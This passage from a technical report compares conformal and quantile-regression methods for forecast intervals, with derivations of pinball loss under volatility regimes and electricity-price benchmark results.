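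With η fixed at 0.1, a miss widens quantile tracking's half-width by 0.09 and a hit narrows it by 0.01. In the example where volatility jumps from 1 to 3, the half-width would rise from 1.64 to about 2.6 after 25 days, giving coverage of about 61%. It would keep rising towards the correct 4.93, because the largest past error doesn't limit it.

ACI and quantile tracking both use only whether an outcome fell outside the interval, not how far outside it fell. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, identify this as their main weakness after a sudden jump in volatility. In the GARCH equation from the start of the report, an error of 10 raises the volatility forecast from 1.2 to 3.4, which makes the next day's 90% interval 2.75 times as wide. Quantile tracking adds 0.09 whether the error is 3 or 10. Cho and Matteson prove that if the jump is large enough and the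 first error after it is typical of the new regime, the GARCH interval is closer to the correct one at the next step. The advantage reverses if the large error was a one-off spike.

PID also has several settings to choose. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests 343 controllers with different settings in a simulation. At a 90% target, all of them covered between 90.1% and 90.9% of outcomes, but their average interval widths differed more. A controller with standard settings averaged 0.360, while the narrowest one with at least 90% coverage averaged 0.348. Nobody could have picked that controller in advance, so the paper's method, PID-Expert, runs all 343 side by side and averages their half-widths, giving more weight to controllers with narrow intervals and few misses. Its intervals had an average width of 0.352 and covered 90.3% of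 outcomes.

They then compared it with a version of AgACI that combines working levels, using simulated and real series. The table gives Winkler scores for 90% intervals, divided by the average error of a naive forecast. In the simulations, the intervals are centred on zero while the mean of the series moves, so the typical error changes in size.

| Series | AgACI | Conformal PID | PID-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
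| Simulated, no change | 3.658 | 3.788 | 3.705 |
| Simulated, gradual change | 5.862 | 5.367 | 5.267 |
| Simulated, abrupt change | 4.732 | 4.596 | 4.507 |
| Hourly bike rentals, Washington, DC | 3.58 | 3.65 | 3.57 |
| Electricity demand, Ordos, China | 3.26 | 3.33 | 3.25 |

PID-Expert beat standard PID throughout, by 1.9% to 2.4%. The feedback on widths clearly helped in the simulations with changing errors. On the two real series, AgACI was better than standard PID and nearly equal to PID-Expert. In the simulation with abrupt changes, however, PID-Expert's narrower intervals reduced average coverage in its worst 500-period stretch to 87.3%, compared with 88.8% for standard PID. The corresponding figure for AgACI was 84.8%.

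### Modelling the errors

*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) describes two methods by Xu and Xie that take a different approach. The first, from 2021, is ensemble batch prediction intervals (EnbPI). The forecaster fits many copies of a model to random resamples of the data, then forecasts each past date by averaging only the copies that did not use that date. The resulting errors are close to out-of-sample, so the forecaster doesn't need to set aside a separate calibration sample. A moving window of these errors determines the interval's width.

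EnbPI's coverage approaches the target in large samples if the errors are stationary and their dependence fades quickly enough. But its intervals adjust to changes in volatility only as fast as old errors leave the window, as in historical simulation with a moving window.

Sequential predictive conformal inference (SPCI), from 2023, forecasts the quantiles of the next error by quantile regression on recent errors, usually with a random forest. The forecaster adds those quantiles to the point forecast. SPCI therefore combines quantile regression with conformal prediction, and its inputs reflect the size of recent errors, which QRA's do not. Unlike a linear model, a random forest can also learn that large errors in either direction signal a wide distribution. A later section describes how O'Connor and colleagues applied both methods to electricity prices.

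SPCI lacks the finite-sample guarantee because its coverage depends on how well the regression estimates the quantiles. In simulations with strongly autocorrelated errors and a 90% coverage target, Manokhin measured 85% coverage for SPCI and 89% for EnbPI.

SPCI chooses the two quantiles, 90 percentage points apart, that give the narrowest interval, so when errors are skewed its upper bound may not be a 95% quantile forecast.

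### Long-run coverage and coverage in each regime

A forecaster could satisfy ACI's coverage guarantee without looking at any data, using intervals that are useless every day. Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*, note that an interval covering every possible price 90% of the time, and no price the rest of the time, has exactly 90% coverage.

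ACI can drift towards this behaviour. Suppose the calibration sample contains only calm days, its largest score is 3, and the forecaster never updates the sample. When the volatile regime arrives, no finite interval covers more than 68% of outcomes. If that regime lasts, ACI can reach 90% long-run coverage only by issuing infinite intervals on more than two-thirds of days. Adding each new score to the sample solves this problem, but the first weeks after a jump in volatility remain difficult.

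Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Intervals with 98% coverage on calm days and 57% on volatile ones can also average 90%, as can intervals that miss too often during each volatile spell and make up for it by being too wide afterwards. Average width may not reveal the problem either. One infinite interval makes the mean width infinite, so some studies report the median, which doesn't show whether any intervals were infinite.

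Cho and Matteson took 80% intervals from three pretrained forecasting models (Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM) on four series and measured local coverage over every run of 100 consecutive forecasts. The table shows the root-mean-square difference between that coverage and 80%, in percentage points, for Chronos forecasts one to four steps ahead.

| Method | Bike rentals | Colorado River flow | New York electricity demand | Nitrogen dioxide, Pasadena |
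|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos's own intervals | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| ACI | 10.0 | 19.2 | 15.4 | 15.7 |
| Quantile tracking | 9.6 | 17.7 | 11.9 | 10.2 |
| EnbPI | 10.9 | 21.0 | 15.9 | 17.3 |
| SPCI | 9.9 | 17.1 | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| Volatility-corrected | 5.1 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 6.4 |

Even a perfect forecast with independent misses would score 4.0, because 100 outcomes are a small sample. ACI's overall coverage was almost exactly right, between 79.5% and 80.4% on all four series, but its local coverage was far off.

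All four conformal methods had less stable local coverage than the intervals they were meant to improve, probably because they started from plain forecast errors and discarded the changing widths that Chronos had already predicted. The volatility-corrected method keeps those widths. It divides each past error by its predicted spread, fits a GARCH model to the resulting ratios, and multiplies the next predicted spread by the GARCH forecast. This resembles Hull and White's rescaling, but uses a fitted distribution instead of empirical quantiles.

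Cho and Matteson report coverage and median width but no proper score. They ran ACI and quantile tracking with default step sizes, although trying other values did not eliminate the difference. The corrected intervals were narrower than ACI's on three of the four series and about 7% wider on the fourth, bike rentals. Their advantage shrank for 95% intervals at longer horizons, where GARCH forecasts return to the long-run average and an error in the assumed tail shape matters more.

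### Tests on electricity prices

Dutot and colleagues tested conformal methods on French day-ahead prices from 2020 and 2021, when a surge in gas prices made the last four months of 2021 extremely volatile. They forecast prices for five hours of each day with several kinds of quantile model, including linear regression and random forests. Only two kinds of model reached their stated coverage before September 2021, and none did afterwards.

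A simple rolling version of conformalized quantile regression (CQR) did not correct the low coverage in either period. It fitted the model to the older half of the data and calibrated it on the newer half, so the model was out of date by the time the forecaster used it. Refitting the model before each calibration day, so that each calibration error came from a newly fitted model, restored coverage before September 2021 and narrowed the shortfall afterwards. AgACI improved late-2021 coverage further but still left it too low. A later section covers rolling recalibration in the British market.

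Dutot and colleagues got the best results by applying AgACI to every model and then combining the models, with weights updated daily and separately for each bound. For the widest intervals, the lower bound relied mostly on random forests and the upper bound on additive models, which can extrapolate beyond past prices. Corrections based on past misses could not fully make up for models having been trained only on lower prices.

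In *On-line conformalized neural networks ensembles for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, Brusaferri, Ballarino and colleagues (2024) added feedback control to neural networks that predict quantiles directly. They first corrected each bound with CQR, using 182 days of calibration data, then applied the proportional and integral parts of conformal PID to the correction for each hour of the day. The table gives results for Germany and northern Italy, two of the seven markets they studied.

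| Method | Coverage of 80% intervals | Winkler score, 80% intervals | Pinball loss, averaged over deciles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 79% / 81% | 20.27 / 22.64 | 1.549 / 1.847 |
| QRA | 78% / 78% | 20.62 / 23.07 | 1.557 / 1.861 |
| Neural-network quantiles | 75% / 73% | 17.71 / 22.07 | 1.474 / 1.806 |
| The same with CQR | 78% / 77% | 17.50 / 21.89 | 1.462 / 1.804 |
| The same with CQR and feedback control | 80% / 80% | 17.45 / 21.79 | 1.459 / 1.803 |

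Feedback control brought coverage to the target in both markets but lowered the pinball loss by only 0.1% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement over QRA came from the networks' own quantiles, whose spread varies with demand, wind and other inputs. Brusaferri and colleagues used the same control settings for every market and coverage level, and coverage overshot the target in some cases. In Sicily, for example, the controlled 20% intervals covered 22% of prices. The test periods ended in August 2019 for Italy and December 2020 for Germany, before the energy crisis.

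### When plain conformal prediction is enough

Sabashvili's benchmark, published in January 2026, compared eight methods on more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries and industries. An automatically selected ARIMA model, a standard statistical model for time series, supplied the point forecasts for the next 12 months. Five methods reached the 90% target:

- multi-step split conformal prediction, which ranks past errors separately for each forecast horizon
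- ACI
- AcMCP, a relative of conformal PID for forecasts several steps ahead
- a method that pools errors across series
- the ARIMA model's own formula

EnbPI, SPCI and the conformal intervals built into the software library statsforecast fell short of their target coverage, SPCI by the most. Once Sabashvili had added enough series to separate the top three methods, multi-step split conformal prediction had the best Winkler score, followed by the ARIMA formula and then ACI. The simplest conformal method therefore beat those designed to adapt. Monthly series are short, so a method that learns from one miss at a time has few chances to adjust.

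Statsforecast's intervals probably failed because of the software's default settings. Sabashvili kept those defaults, and Manokhin found that they use only two past errors, too few to give a valid finite 90% interval. On simulated data, the default intervals covered 63% to 65% of outcomes.

The simple method, multi-step split conformal prediction, also did better in Manokhin's own tests on daily births in the United States, the daily flow of the Saugeen River in Canada and hourly electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria. Recalibrated at every step on all errors known so far, it covered 91.0%, 91.3% and 90.8% of outcomes at a 90% target. AcMCP without its scorecaster covered between 89.3% and 89.9%, but its median interval widths were 1.6 to 3.1 times as large. The coverage figures are for marginal coverage only.

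## Why the best method changes from one quantile to another

A method that adapts to volatility has to estimate more quantities from the same data. Ignoring volatility and estimating extra quantities both raise the expected pinball loss, but by amounts that vary with the quantile. A method can therefore have the lowest loss at the 95th percentile but a higher loss than a simpler method at the median. Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite a South Australian case in which Cornell and colleagues found that a quantile regression forest had the lowest pinball loss at quantiles from 0.90 to 0.975.

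Both drawbacks can be calculated in the two-regime example, where errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 on 80% of days and 3 on the rest.

### The cost of ignoring volatility

The pinball loss of a forecast q at level τ can be rewritten as

τ·(y − q) + max(q − y, 0)

Measure everything from the point forecast, and suppose the error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If q = σz, the first term averages −τσz and the second averages σ[φ(z) + zΦ(z)], where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The expected loss is therefore

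σ·[φ(z) + z·(Φ(z) − τ)]

At the correct quantile, Φ(z) = τ, so the expected loss reduces to σφ(z). In the example, σ averages 1.4, so a forecaster who knows the regime has an average loss of 1.4·φ(z).

A forecaster who pools all past errors uses the same quantile c every day. Because c has the right coverage overall, the terms in Φ(z) − τ cancel across the two regimes, and the average loss is 0.8·φ(c) + 0.6·φ(c/3).

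| Quantile | Correct quantile, calm / volatile | Pooled quantile | Ideal loss | Pooled loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0% |
| 75th | 0.67 / 2.02 | 0.79 | 0.445 | 0.464 | 4% |
| 95th | 1.64 / 4.93 | 2.37 | 0.144 | 0.194 | 35% |
| 99th | 2.33 / 6.98 | 4.93 | 0.037 | 0.062 | 66% |

Pooling errors from calm and volatile days does not increase the loss at the median, because the median error is zero in both regimes. Further from the median, the correct quantiles for the two regimes differ, and the pooled quantile is wrong for both. At the 95th percentile, the pooled forecast's loss is 18% above the ideal on calm days and 57% above it on volatile days. At the 99th, errors on calm days almost never exceed the pooled quantile, so nearly all the misses occur on volatile days.

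Losses are much smaller in the tails, so the problem barely affects a score averaged over all quantiles. The pooled forecast's CRPS is only 5.4% above the ideal.

### The cost of estimating more

Raising a quantile forecast by a tiny amount δ changes its expected loss by (F(q) − τ)·δ, as the first section showed. Adding up these changes from the true quantile to the estimated one gives the excess loss, as in a proof in *Colorful Pinball* (2025). Close to the true quantile, F(q) − τ grows in proportion to the distance, at a rate equal to the error density f. An estimate that is off by e therefore has an excess loss of about ½·f·e². *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025) proves an upper bound of the same form, with the maximum density in place of f.

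The remaining ingredient is the typical size of e². The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the large-sample covariance of quantile regression coefficients. If the density at the quantile is the same on all days, that covariance implies an average squared error of p·τ(1 − τ)/(n·f²) for a regression with p coefficients and n observations. Multiplying by f/2 gives the expected excess loss:

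p·τ(1 − τ) / (2n·f)

For normal errors, f is φ(z)/σ and the ideal loss is σφ(z), so σ cancels when one is divided by the other. As a share of the ideal loss, the cost is

(p/2n) · τ(1 − τ)/φ(z)²

The second factor is 1.57 at the median, 1.86 at the 75th percentile, 4.47 at the 95th and 13.9 at the 99th. It grows because φ(z)² shrinks faster than τ(1 − τ). QRA with three forecasts and a constant, fitted to eight weeks of data, has p = 4 and n = 56. Estimation error then adds about 6%, 7%, 16% and 50% to the ideal loss at these quantiles.

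If one of the three forecasts reveals the regime, the regression can fit the correct quantiles, and its only disadvantage is estimation error. The only disadvantage of an error distribution pooled over a very long history is that it does not adjust for volatility. In this case, the pooled distribution does better by 0% to 6% at the median and by 4% to 7% at the 75th percentile, but the regression does better by 16% to 35% at the 95th. The two perform equally well at roughly the 80th percentile.

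The pool also has the lower CRPS. Averaged over all quantiles, estimation error raises the CRPS above its ideal value by a fraction p/n, whatever the shape of the error distribution. That increase is 7.1% here, compared with 5.4% for the pool. A forecaster who chose by CRPS would therefore pick the pool and get a much worse 95% quantile.

The pool needs a long history for this comparison. If we estimated it from the same 56 days, its loss would be about 1% higher at the median and the 75th percentile and 8% higher at the 95th, but the ranking at each of those levels would stay the same.

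### The 99th percentile

At the 99th percentile, the formula gives the regression an advantage, 50% against 66%, but the 50% is not reliable. With 56 days, only 0.56 observations should lie above the true quantile, so the fitted plane passes through four observations and lies above the rest.

A new outcome can exceed the plane fitted to the 56 days only if it is one of the four points that a plane fitted to all 57 days, including the new one, passes through. Under exchangeability, the chance of that is at most 4/57, so outcomes could exceed a supposed 99% quantile as much as 7% of the time.

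The formula also treats forecasts that are too low and too high alike, which is badly wrong this far into the tail. With normal errors, a 99% quantile forecast that is one standard deviation too low adds more than four times as much expected loss as one that is too high by the same amount.

*Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji, 2016) suggests that the usual normal approximation to the coefficient estimates is good enough when there are at least 30 expected tail observations per coefficient. By this rule, a regression with four coefficients would need 2,400 days of data at the 95th percentile and 12,000 at the 99th. An earlier paper, also titled *Extremal quantile regression*, simulated a regression for the 2.5% quantile with 500 observations, of which 12.5 would be expected in the tail. The coefficient estimates had a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution that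 the normal approximation did not capture.

By that rule, the 16% at the 95th percentile is rough too. But the loss formula needs only the average squared error, so it can be more accurate than the normal approximation. For a single constant estimated from 56 normal errors, the formula gives an added loss of 4.0% at the 95th percentile and 12.4% at the 99th, while direct calculation gives 3.9% and about 11.5%. The danger at the 99th percentile comes from estimating four coefficients with less than one tail observation.

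For such cases, Chernozhukov and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to estimate a less extreme quantile, where data are adequate, and extrapolate from it by assuming that the tail follows a power law. This removes much of the noise but adds the risk that the assumed tail is wrong.

### How sample size and volatility move the ranking

The first four rows of the next table show how much pooling reduces accuracy when the volatile fifth of days has a standard deviation 1.5 to 5 times that of calm days. The last three show how much estimating four coefficients reduces accuracy for calibration samples of different lengths.

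| Extra loss, as a share of the ideal | Median | 75th | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, volatile days 1.5 times calm | 0% | 0.6% | 4% | 10% |
| Pooled, 2 times | 0% | 1.8% | 13% | 29% |
| Pooled, 3 times | 0% | 4.3% | 35% | 66% |
| Pooled, 5 times | 0% | 8.4% | 71% | 115% |
| Four coefficients, 56 days | 5.6% | 6.6% | 16% | 50% |
| Four coefficients, 182 days | 1.7% | 2.0% | 5% | 15% |
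| Four coefficients, 728 days | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1% | 4% |

When volatile errors are twice the size of calm ones, the pool does better with 56 days of data, even at the 95th percentile. With 182 days and the same error sizes, the regression does much better at the 95th percentile, and the two perform almost equally at the 75th. When volatile errors are only 1.5 times as large, 182 days are barely enough for the regression to match the pool at the 95th percentile. The regression never does better at the median, but with two years of data its disadvantage there is too small to matter.

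The error added by estimating the coefficients depends only on p/n, the ratio of coefficients to days of data, so it is the same for 13 coefficients and 182 days as for four coefficients and 56 days. QRM averages the forecasts first, so it has only two coefficients to estimate however many forecasts there are.

Uniejewski's German and Spanish results provide a check on the formula. Moving from QRA with five forecasts to QRM removes four of six coefficients, with 182 days of data. The formula predicts that this should lower the pinball loss by about 2% over all percentiles and 6% in the outer ten. The actual reductions were about 1% and 4.0% to 5.5%, respectively. The formula correctly predicts a larger reduction in the outer percentiles but overestimates both reductions, perhaps because averaging the forecasts discarded some useful information.

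Forecasters can adapt with less added loss by rescaling past errors by a volatility estimate, σ̂, which changes every quantile through one number. If σ̂ is wrong by a small proportion d, the quantile is wrong by σzd, and the loss rises by about ½·z²·d² of its ideal value. An exponentially weighted estimate with λ = 0.94 is typically off by about 12% when volatility is steady and errors are normal. This adds nothing to the loss at the median, 0.4% at the 75th percentile, 2% at the 95th and 4% at the 99th. These increases are all far smaller than the one from estimating four free coefficients on 56 days, but rescaling lacks the regression's flexibility.

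### Symmetry

Conformal prediction with absolute errors reduces the amount of estimation in a different way, by assuming that the two tails are alike. The variance formulas in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (Das, Yaghooti and colleagues, 2026) imply that when errors are symmetric, the variance of the upper bound at level τ is 1 − 1/(2τ) times what it would be with signed errors. This ratio is 33% at the 75th percentile, 47% at the 95th and 49% at the 99th. It is zero at the median because the method uses the point forecast there.

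With 182 normal errors, using absolute errors reduces the loss by 0.4% of the ideal loss at the median, 0.3% at the 75th percentile, 0.6% at the 95th and 1.9% at the 99th. But absolute errors can't correct a biased point forecast. A bias of b adds about ½·(b/σ)² to the relative loss at every quantile, so a bias of a tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.5%. With that bias, absolute errors are slightly worse near the centre and better in the tails. Uniejewski found the same pattern, with conformal prediction slightly worse than historical simulation over all 99 percentiles and slightly better in the outer ten. A small bias would be enough to explain this, though other explanations are possible.

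Das and colleagues also find that, when errors are symmetric, the forecasting model's own mistakes lengthen a symmetric interval in proportion to their average square. If the interval is built from signed errors instead, only the variation of those mistakes around their average affects its length, because the error quantiles shift by the average.

Skewness does much more damage than a small bias. In the earlier example, the point forecast is 80 and the price is 70 plus an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 10. Even with unlimited data, quantiles read off a symmetric interval have these excess losses:

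| Quantile | 5th | Median | 75th | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra loss from assuming symmetry | 34% | 6% | 2% | 10% | 7% |

Assuming symmetric errors reduces accuracy at the median because the point forecast is the mean, which lies above the median. The reduction is smallest at the 75th percentile, where the symmetric bound happens to fall near the correct one, so a comparison at that level alone would make the assumption look nearly harmless.

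In *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, Cuonzo and Deliu (2026) simulated series of 3,000 observations whose errors had a long lower tail. Standard conformal intervals had satisfactory coverage overall, but outcomes fell below the lower bound too often and above the upper bound too rarely. Calibrating each bound separately corrected this and made the intervals slightly wider.

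The extra width can be a drawback with small samples. In an experiment with 40 training points in *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction* (2024), signed errors gave wider 90% intervals on average than absolute errors. Part of the reason may be rounding, which happens once for each bound. Das and colleagues show that coverage can exceed its target by up to 2/(n + 1) with signed errors, twice the limit for absolute errors. With 56 calibration errors, the limits are 3.5 and 1.8 percentage points.

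Allain, Da Veiga and Staber (2026), in *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares*, penalize asymmetry and use the data to set the strength of the penalty, so the intervals can be anywhere from fully symmetric to fully asymmetric. They report that allowing some asymmetry can help when the sample is small or the model is biased, so a small sample doesn't automatically favour full symmetry.

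### What a coverage guarantee leaves out

A coverage guarantee does not limit the pinball loss at each bound. In the two-regime example, the pooled 90% interval has exactly 90% coverage, but the loss at each bound is 35% above the ideal.

QRA's intervals can cover too few outcomes even when its pinball loss is fairly low. With three forecasts and 56 days of data, its 90% interval would cover about 85% of outcomes by Bai and colleagues' formula, but its estimated loss at each bound is only 16% above the ideal. QRA would therefore be the better choice by pinball loss, even though the pool has better coverage.

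Correcting coverage may also do little to reduce pinball loss, because the expected loss is nearly flat around the correct quantile. Suppose errors are normal and a forecaster's 95% quantile actually covers 92.6% of outcomes, the average coverage that Bai and colleagues' formula gives for one bound. Moving the quantile to its correct position lowers the expected loss by only about 2%. This helps explain how recalibration can raise a forecast's coverage by several percentage points but hardly improve its score.

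### Why this is a sketch

The calculation assumes that the regression has the true volatility regime as an input. With only a noisy signal of the regime, it would still have estimation error, plus some of the error that comes from ignoring volatility, so its advantage in the tails would be smaller.

The estimation formula also assumes that the error density is the same every day, but in the example it varies. *Inference in Functional Linear Quantile Regression* (2016) gives a more general variance formula that allows the density to differ. If two of the four coefficients describe the regimes and the other two belong to inputs unrelated to them, the estimation penalties with 56 days rise by about an eighth, to 6%, 7%, 18% and 56%, and the rankings stay the same.

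The assumption that errors are normal matters more. Under a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, the formula gives 5%, 6%, 18% and 73% when volatility is constant. Heavier tails also make the large-sample theory less reliable. *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009) found that normal approximations for extreme quantiles get worse as tails get heavier. If errors are skewed, the median error changes with volatility, so pooling introduces bias at the median too.

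This comparison assumes that both methods start from an equally good point forecast, but QRA's weights could improve on it. Because the ideal loss is proportional to σ, making the errors 6% smaller would offset all the extra loss from estimation at the median with 56 days of data. QRA can therefore have the lower loss at the centre of the distribution when its input forecasts complement one another.

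Finally, the calculation ignores that volatile days come in runs, which means a 56-day window may contain none. The regression then has no data for estimating the quantiles of volatile days, and its loss on the first of them could be far higher than the formula gives.

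## Direct comparisons on electricity prices

Based on the calculations in the previous section, adjusting for volatility should help most in the tails and hardly at all near the median. Results from studies of electricity prices are mostly consistent with this. But many of these studies change the point forecasts or the calibration sample along with the interval method, so a better score isn't always due to the interval method.

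### Kath and Ziel's three markets

Kath and Ziel compared normalised conformal prediction, past errors and QRA on three sets of hourly prices:

- Nord Pool day-ahead prices, with a test period of 182 days in the second half of 2013
- German intraday prices, averaged over all trades for each delivery hour, with a test period of 831 days from June 2014 to September 2016
- price data from the 2014 forecasting competition, whose organisers never named the market, with a test period of 365 days ending in December 2013

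They forecast each hour of the day separately and refitted the models daily on the previous 330 days. The point forecasts came from LASSO regression, a nearest-neighbour method that averages prices on the most similar past days, and support vector regression, which can fit nonlinear relationships. A naive forecast repeated the price of the previous day or week.

The past-error intervals used quantiles of the model's absolute errors on all 330 days, the same days it was fitted to. The usual empirical error distribution uses signed errors, preferably out-of-sample. For the conformal intervals, the model was fitted to a random 75% of the days, and the other 82 or so were used for calibration. A second model of the same type predicted the size of each error. QRA combined the LASSO, nearest-neighbour and support vector forecasts, using weights estimated on eight weeks of data.

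The table gives Winkler scores for 50% and 90% intervals, where lower is better:

| Method | Nord Pool, 50% / 90% | German intraday, 50% / 90% | Competition, 50% / 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, past errors | 6.4 / 15.0 | 26.7 / 54.8 | 34.1 / 97.6 |
| LASSO, past errors | 5.4 / 11.2 | 13.6 / 26.7 | 22.2 / 57.3 |
| LASSO, conformal | 5.2 / 10.8 | 13.7 / 26.5 | 24.3 / 52.0 |
| Nearest neighbour, past errors | 6.6 / 13.3 | 22.6 / 41.3 | 46.0 / 146.5 |
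| Nearest neighbour, conformal | 6.1 / 11.2 | 26.1 / 49.6 | 48.4 / 142.7 |
| Support vector, past errors | 4.7 / 10.8 | 14.3 / 28.7 | 27.9 / 89.2 |
| Support vector, conformal | 4.8 / 9.4 | 15.0 / 30.1 | 27.5 / 67.5 |
| QRA | 4.7 / 10.2 | 14.5 / 31.5 | 26.3 / 48.6 |

On Nord Pool, QRA had the narrowest 90% intervals, averaging 6.2 euros wide, but they covered only 80.9% of prices. The support vector conformal intervals averaged 6.7 euros wide and covered 90.3%, which gave them the best score. Intervals built from the same model's past errors averaged 8.3 euros wide and covered 93.3%. All the past-error intervals covered too many prices here, probably because the test period was calmer than the months before it. At the 50% level, these three methods scored almost the same.

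The ranking of methods changed most clearly between the 90% and 50% intervals in the competition data. QRA had the best score at 90%, 15% below LASSO with past errors, but at 50% LASSO with past errors was best and QRA scored 18% worse. QRA's 90% intervals were much wider than LASSO's conformal intervals, at 30.4 dollars against 21.4, although both covered between 87% and 88% of prices. Judging by the scores, when QRA missed, the price was about 7 dollars outside the interval on average, compared with about 12 dollars for the conformal intervals. This would be expected if QRA's intervals widened when large errors were likely.

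On German intraday prices, the LASSO forecast scored best at both coverage levels, and its intervals scored almost the same whether they came from conformal prediction or past errors. The choice of point forecast mattered far more. Replacing LASSO with the nearest-neighbour forecast worsened the score of the 90% conformal intervals from 26.5 to 49.6.

Conformal prediction did better on Christoffersen's joint test, which checks both the number of misses and whether they cluster. The table shows how many of the 24 hours passed for 90% intervals:

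| Method | Nord Pool | German intraday | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO, past errors | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| LASSO, conformal | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| QRA | 4 | 8 | 3 |

On the competition data, QRA had the better Winkler score but passed for fewer hours than LASSO with conformal intervals.

### Results by percentile

Kath and Ziel also calculated the pinball loss at every fifth percentile except the median. Normalised conformal prediction did worse than the much simpler past-error method in the middle percentiles but better in the outer ones. Any of the three methods could be best at a given percentile, depending on the market, and the differences were small unless the point forecast was the naive or nearest-neighbour one.

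The interval scores show the same pattern. In each of nine pairs, the conformal and past-error intervals use the same point forecast. Conformal prediction scored better in seven pairs at the 90% level, but in only three at the 50% level.

Coverage was furthest from its stated level around the 45th and 55th percentiles. Prices are densest near the middle of the distribution, so even a small error in a quantile forecast there puts many outcomes on the wrong side of it, though each adds little to the loss. On Nord Pool, some 50% intervals had nearly the right coverage even though the 25th and 75th percentiles that bounded them were less accurate.

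### Which part of conformal prediction helps

Kath and Ziel then tested three features of their conformal method separately: symmetry (the use of absolute errors), the random split, and normalisation by a predicted error size. They tried all eight combinations with each forecast, market and coverage level, which gave 144 results. These are the Winkler scores for the support vector forecast on Nord Pool at 90%:

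| | Neither split nor normalised | Split only | Normalised only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed errors | 11.1 | 11.1 | 21.6 | 20.2 |
| Absolute errors | 10.8 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |

Normalisation accounts for most of the improvement. Signed errors without normalisation or the split score 11.1. Symmetry lowers the score to 10.8, normalisation lowers it to 9.6, and the split lowers it to 9.4.

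The scores for normalised signed errors are probably very high because the second model seems to have predicted the signed error, and Kath and Ziel then divided by the absolute value of that prediction. Signed errors average close to zero on both calm and volatile days, so a prediction of them contains little information about spread. Hull and White's method avoids this problem because it divides signed errors by an estimate of volatility.

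When the other two features were absent, symmetry lowered the 90% score for every forecast in every market, by between 3% and 28%. Kath and Ziel had not expected such a clear effect and took it as evidence that the errors were symmetric. But with 330 symmetric errors, the gain in precision should reduce the loss by less than 1%, so much of the improvement must have another cause. Perhaps the errors in the 330 days were biased in one direction and later errors were not, in which case signed quantiles would have carried the old bias forward.

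Comparing plain and normalised conformal prediction shows the effect of normalisation most clearly, since both use absolute errors and a random split. The table shows how much normalisation changed the Winkler score. A few of the scores used to calculate these changes differ slightly from those in the first table.

| Forecast | Nord Pool, 50% / 90% | German intraday, 50% / 90% | Competition, 50% / 90% |
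|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | −4% / −2% | −4% / −7% | −3% / −27% |
| Nearest neighbour | −3% / −19% | +10% / +12% | +2% / −5% |
| Support vector | −2% / −15% | −1% / −1% | −3% / −26% |

The largest improvements were all at the 90% level. In the two-regime example, where errors are three times as large on a fifth of days, replacing the pooled quantiles with the correct ones would lower the score by 4% at the 50% level and 26% at the 90% level. The LASSO and support vector results on the competition data are very close to these figures. The close match is a coincidence, but the theory does predict a larger improvement at 90% than at 50%.

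Kath and Ziel's nearest-neighbour forecast did badly on German intraday prices because it averaged the 200 most similar days out of only about 248 available after the random split. Both the price forecast and the predicted error size were therefore close to plain averages, a problem that has little to do with volatility.

The random split leaves fewer days for fitting the model and only about 82 errors for setting the width. With absolute errors and no normalisation, splitting made the 90% score worse in all nine cases, but with normalisation it improved the score in six of the nine. A model fitted to its own training errors predicts new error sizes poorly, and calibrating on separate days partly corrects for this.

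Much of the pattern across percentiles arises because normalisation improves scores too little near the median to make up for the training data lost to the split. For LASSO on the competition data, the split raised the 50% score from 22.2 to 25.5, and normalisation lowered it only to 24.8. At 90%, the split raised the score from 57.3 to 70.8, but normalisation lowered it to 52.0.

Repeating the split many times and combining the results can reduce this drawback. In *From electricity prices to profits*, Weron and Maciejowska (2026) tested a method of this kind, which also averages over training windows of different lengths, on German and Spanish day-ahead prices from 2022 to 2024. The method generally had better coverage and CRPS than historical simulation and QRM, the version of QRA that uses the average forecast as its only input.

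### Eight weeks against 330 days

QRA was at a disadvantage in Kath and Ziel's comparison because it had to estimate a weight for each of three forecasts, separately for each quantile, from 56 days of data. The past-error method used 330 errors to find one number. The conformal method used about 82 errors to do the same, and another 248 days to fit its model of error size.

If volatility is stable, the formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of this effect. Extending QRA's window from 56 to 182 days should lower its 90% Winkler score by 7% if it estimates three coefficients and by 10% if it estimates four. Kath and Ziel's equation has no constant, which would make it three. On Nord Pool, QRA's score would fall from 10.2 to between 9.2 and 9.4, about level with the best conformal score. On German intraday prices, it would fall from 31.5 to about 29, still worse than LASSO's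 26.5.

Earlier results also suggest that QRA can do better on Nord Pool than it did in Kath and Ziel's tests. Nowotarski and Weron tested a version with six time series forecasts on the same 26 weeks, and its 90% intervals had nearly the same coverage and width as the support vector conformal intervals. Kath and Ziel suggest that their choice of point forecasts may explain why their QRA results were weaker than earlier ones on some measures.

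The random split may also have put the conformal method at a small disadvantage. The model trained on days both before and after each calibration day, so its errors on calibration days could be smaller than its errors on future days, which would make the intervals too narrow. Kath and Ziel did not test whether the differences in scores were larger than chance would produce, and 182 days is a short test period for 90% intervals.

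### Isotonic QRA

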